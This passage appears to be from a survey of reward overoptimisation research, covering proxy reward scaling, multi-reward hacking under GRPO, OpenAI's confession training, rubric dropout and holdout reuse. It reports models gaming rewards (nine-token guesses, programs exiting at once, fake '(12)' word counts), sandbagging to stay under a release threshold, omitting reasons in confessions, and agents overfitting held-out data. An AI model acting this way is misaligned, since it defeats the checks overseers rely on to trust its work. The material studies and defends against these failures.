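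For the gold score to fall, its relationship with the proxy score must change as the answers become less like those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might be better within the usual range but not beyond it. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra proxy point brings half a gold point on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. A penalty on the KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

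More preference data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases the attainable gain by only about 22%. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

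In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, but in practice developers have to find a check they can trust. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model, the judge, marks as met or not. A cheap judge provided the training reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different company, which cost 20 times as much, graded answers to questions from another source. For medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%.

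Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. The change over time is therefore more informative than the size of the gap. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's scores could still be misleading if its errors changed as the answers did.

### A second reward that delays the problem

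If a held-out target exposes a fault, developers may want to train on it too. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) did something similar with image generators. One reward, GenEval, checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. Models trained on GenEval alone often drew the right objects but simplified the composition and left out the background.

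The researchers then added HPS, a score that predicts which images people prefer. The pictures kept the requested objects and had richer scenes. The shortcuts appeared later and were less severe, but they could still dominate with long enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early. A KL penalty only slowed the process. Runs with and without it showed similar shortcuts once they reached similar rewards.

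The evidence for the delay is a set of example pictures, with no measurement of how long it lasted. Adding rewards may lower the score on the original one. The larger of two image models scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on it alone, and 0.924 when trained on GenEval together with HPS and a third reward for matching the text. However, only a third of the prompts in the joint run came from GenEval's dataset, which could explain some of the difference.

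A model can also raise its HPS without making better pictures, since training on human-preference scores often produced recurring styles and colours. A high HPS is therefore weaker evidence of a good picture once HPS is part of the reward. The developers would then need another check, such as asking people to judge the pictures.

### A second reward that takes over

An extra reward can also ruin performance on the main target. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain how this can happen even when both rewards measure something useful. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and can follow either of two strategies:

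| Strategy | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for a short answer | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Aim for a correct answer | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

Short answers earn a higher total on average, although they are usually wrong, because a model that aims for brevity always achieves it, while one that aims for correctness sometimes fails. If η is the chance that an answer satisfies both rewards, and ρ is the chance that a model aiming for correctness is right in the remaining cases, the short strategy leads by an average of (1 − η)(1 − ρ) points. In the example, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so the lead is 0.09.

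Li and colleagues prove that a common training method, GRPO, will then settle on the short strategy even if the model starts out favouring the correct one. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The proof covers a simplified setting with two yes-or-no rewards, and it follows the average training step, ignoring random variation.

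They tested the idea on mathematics problems with two artificial auxiliary rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and one for a negative final answer. The second reward imitated a faulty grader; only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

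| Reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Both, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Both, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Proposed defence | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

When the brevity reward had the same weight as the main reward, the model gave nine-token guesses. A similar experiment with programs added a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Most programs then exited immediately, so the share of problems solved fell from 59.3% to 10.8%. The total reward kept rising during such failures, so they were visible only in the separate scores.

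Giving the auxiliary reward a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in one of the two mathematics tests, but with a smaller model it didn't prevent the collapse in either. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If none of eight answers is correct and only one is short, the short answer gets a standardised score of √7, or about 2.65, whether the weight on brevity is 0.5 or 0.1. Lowering the weight therefore has no effect on problems so hard that every answer in the group is wrong.

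Li and colleagues' defence, called trust-anchored gating (TAG), gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × short) / (1 + λ)

"Correct" and "short" are each 1 or 0, and λ sets how much brevity counts. With λ = 1, a short correct answer gets 1 point, a long correct answer gets half a point, and a wrong answer gets nothing. Credit for long correct answers seems essential, because rewarding only short correct answers also led to nine-token guesses. Compared with training on correctness alone, TAG shortened answers by 44% but lowered the share of problems solved by 5.3 percentage points.

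To choose the main reward, the method trains a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and selects the reward that changes the model least, on the theory that shortcuts require unusual behaviour. This selected correctness every time, but the auxiliary rewards in these tests were designed to be easy to exploit. The researchers acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward measures the right thing.

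The two studies are compatible. Leaving out the background presumably lowered the HPS score, so HPS discouraged this shortcut to a high GenEval score. In the other study, rewarding correctness did not stop a model from earning the brevity reward with a wrong answer. Before adding a reward, developers can therefore ask how easily a model could earn it while failing at the main task.

### Confessions

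OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

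The rewards are separate so that admitting to cheating doesn't reduce a model's reward for the task. If a model earned a point by cheating on a programming test and would lose it by admitting this, it would do better to stay silent whenever the judge might miss the cheating. With separate rewards, it keeps that point and earns another for admitting the cheating. In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to a tip line that pays people to report themselves and lets them keep what they gained. The separation also prevents the opposite problem, where a model could raise its reward by misbehaving in ways that are easy to confess.

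A model could also fool the confession judge, but Barak and colleagues argue that honest confessions will usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge that grades its answer, so cheating maximises its reward for the answer. Even if a false confession would also succeed half the time, an honest one earns more on average if the confession judge accepts it more than half the time. That acceptance rate is plausible because a model that cheated can show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every possible fault.

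OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it both broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to admit must be higher, and depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth. The announcement gives no overall figure for how often the model broke instructions or what share of violations it admitted.

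In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", after a sentence of a different length. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model reported almost all of the failures. This is good evidence that a second output can expose a shortcut in the first even when the same weak judge scores both, although word counts are unusually easy to check once someone points out the error.

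Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of those confessions were already correct, but it made the model more likely to say it had broken an instruction when it had misbehaved. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, where the model appeared to confess less often after training. In this test, the model knew that a score above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid exceeding the threshold.

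The argument for honesty is weaker when a model claims that it followed every instruction, since checking this can be as hard as checking the answer. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer people's questions honestly but not mention problems they didn't think to ask about. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can sometimes find such problems, and on many of their tests this monitor did better than one that read confessions.

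Models can also confess to things they don't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) took models with no confession training and asked them about four habits, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained them to have. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to these habits in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. An admission is therefore a reason to inspect an answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer is faulty.

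Even with separate rewards, confession training could change the model's answers, because the same network produces both outputs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter in a small add-on to the network, which stays off while the model writes its main answer.

### Training on a test or saving it

Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't correct it. Developers could penalise answers that the model admits were dishonest, but this would bring back its incentive to stay silent. They face a similar choice with any test. They can train on it, which may fix the fault but makes a later pass less informative, or keep it for checking, which leaves the fault in place.

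A post on the Alignment Forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an example. Suppose developers have many ideas for training a model, and 10% of the resulting models are aligned, meaning they have the goals the developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

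If the developers instead train each model to pass, the chance may stay at 10%. The post assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass, and training would probably make that change before changing the model's goals. This is an unproven intuition about how training works. If a fault is easier to fix than to hide, training on the test could be the better choice.

Keeping the test aside for checking also has drawbacks. Only 18 of 100 models pass, so developers would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. They also need some of their ideas to work, because if only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned only to about 2%. If the ideas tend to succeed or fail together, as one commenter expects, trying another helps less.

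A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers can decide separately for each test whether to train on it or keep it aside for checking. Ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of alignment, some more useful for training and others for checking. Developers with several tests for the same fault could train on some and save the rest. The saved tests would be most informative if their weaknesses differed from those of the tests used in training, so that a model couldn't pass them all with one trick.

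### Changing the target during training

Another option is to replace the target before a model has exploited it too far. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers trained a new proxy on fresh comparisons for each of k equal stages of reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

According to this formula, using two proxies in turn would double the highest gold score reachable with a single proxy. But it assumes that every new proxy is as useful as the first and that the distances can be added together. The researchers did not test it, and they note that it can hold only up to some number of stages.

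Yang and colleagues tried a method that needs no new data. At each training step, they randomly removed 30% or 50% of the criteria from each rubric, so that a model couldn't rely on the same ones every time. By step 600, the stronger judge's score on science questions had fallen from its peak by 21.5 points with the full rubrics, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria removed, and 16.4 points with 50% removed.

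The improvement is modest, perhaps because the model still trains on every criterion at some point. Many criteria also overlap. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are absent only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's score. But when Li and colleagues randomly removed rewards from a combination of correctness, brevity and negative answers, the model still exploited both auxiliary rewards and got far fewer problems right.

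### Wearing out a held-out target

A target can become less useful as a check even if no model trains on it. If developers repeatedly test models on the same held-out data and use the results to decide what to try next, they may end up with a model that fits the quirks of that data.

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to choose 32 of 107 computer tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models, and it judged each method by how well five of them could be used to predict the sixth. Over 34 methods, the average error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. But when the researchers tested the methods on a seventh model that the agent had never seen, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00.

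*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how to limit the damage by revealing less about the held-out data. If developers receive k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the data can influence their choices in only that many ways. A detailed score reveals more, which gives developers more ways to fit the data by accident. One of the paper's methods only confirms that a result on the training data also holds on the held-out data, and gives a deliberately imprecise number if it does not.

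*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this idea with AI agents that developed models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. With 5,000 held-out examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the researchers could guarantee with 95% confidence that the first model's measured accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7 points.

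Ordinary reuse of the held-out data caused little overfitting in the experiments. Overfitting became serious when the agents had access to that data and instructions to maximise the score at all costs. In that setting, results at 38 of 102 checkpoints were more than 10% better on the held-out data than on data the agents had not used. How hard someone optimises against held-out data may therefore matter more than how often they use it.

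The safest approach is to keep another set of data for a final check. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of AI research agents, uses one set to guide the search, a second only to choose the final model, and a third for the final check, which neither the agents nor the program directing them can access.

A lower score on the final set doesn't prove that the search overfitted, because the hidden cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a collection of engineering tasks for AI agents, accounts for this by measuring how much an existing reference design's score drops on the same cases. In a task about multistorey buildings, the agents' scores dropped by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of the difference was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases, so overfitting to particular buildings could explain at most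 the other half.
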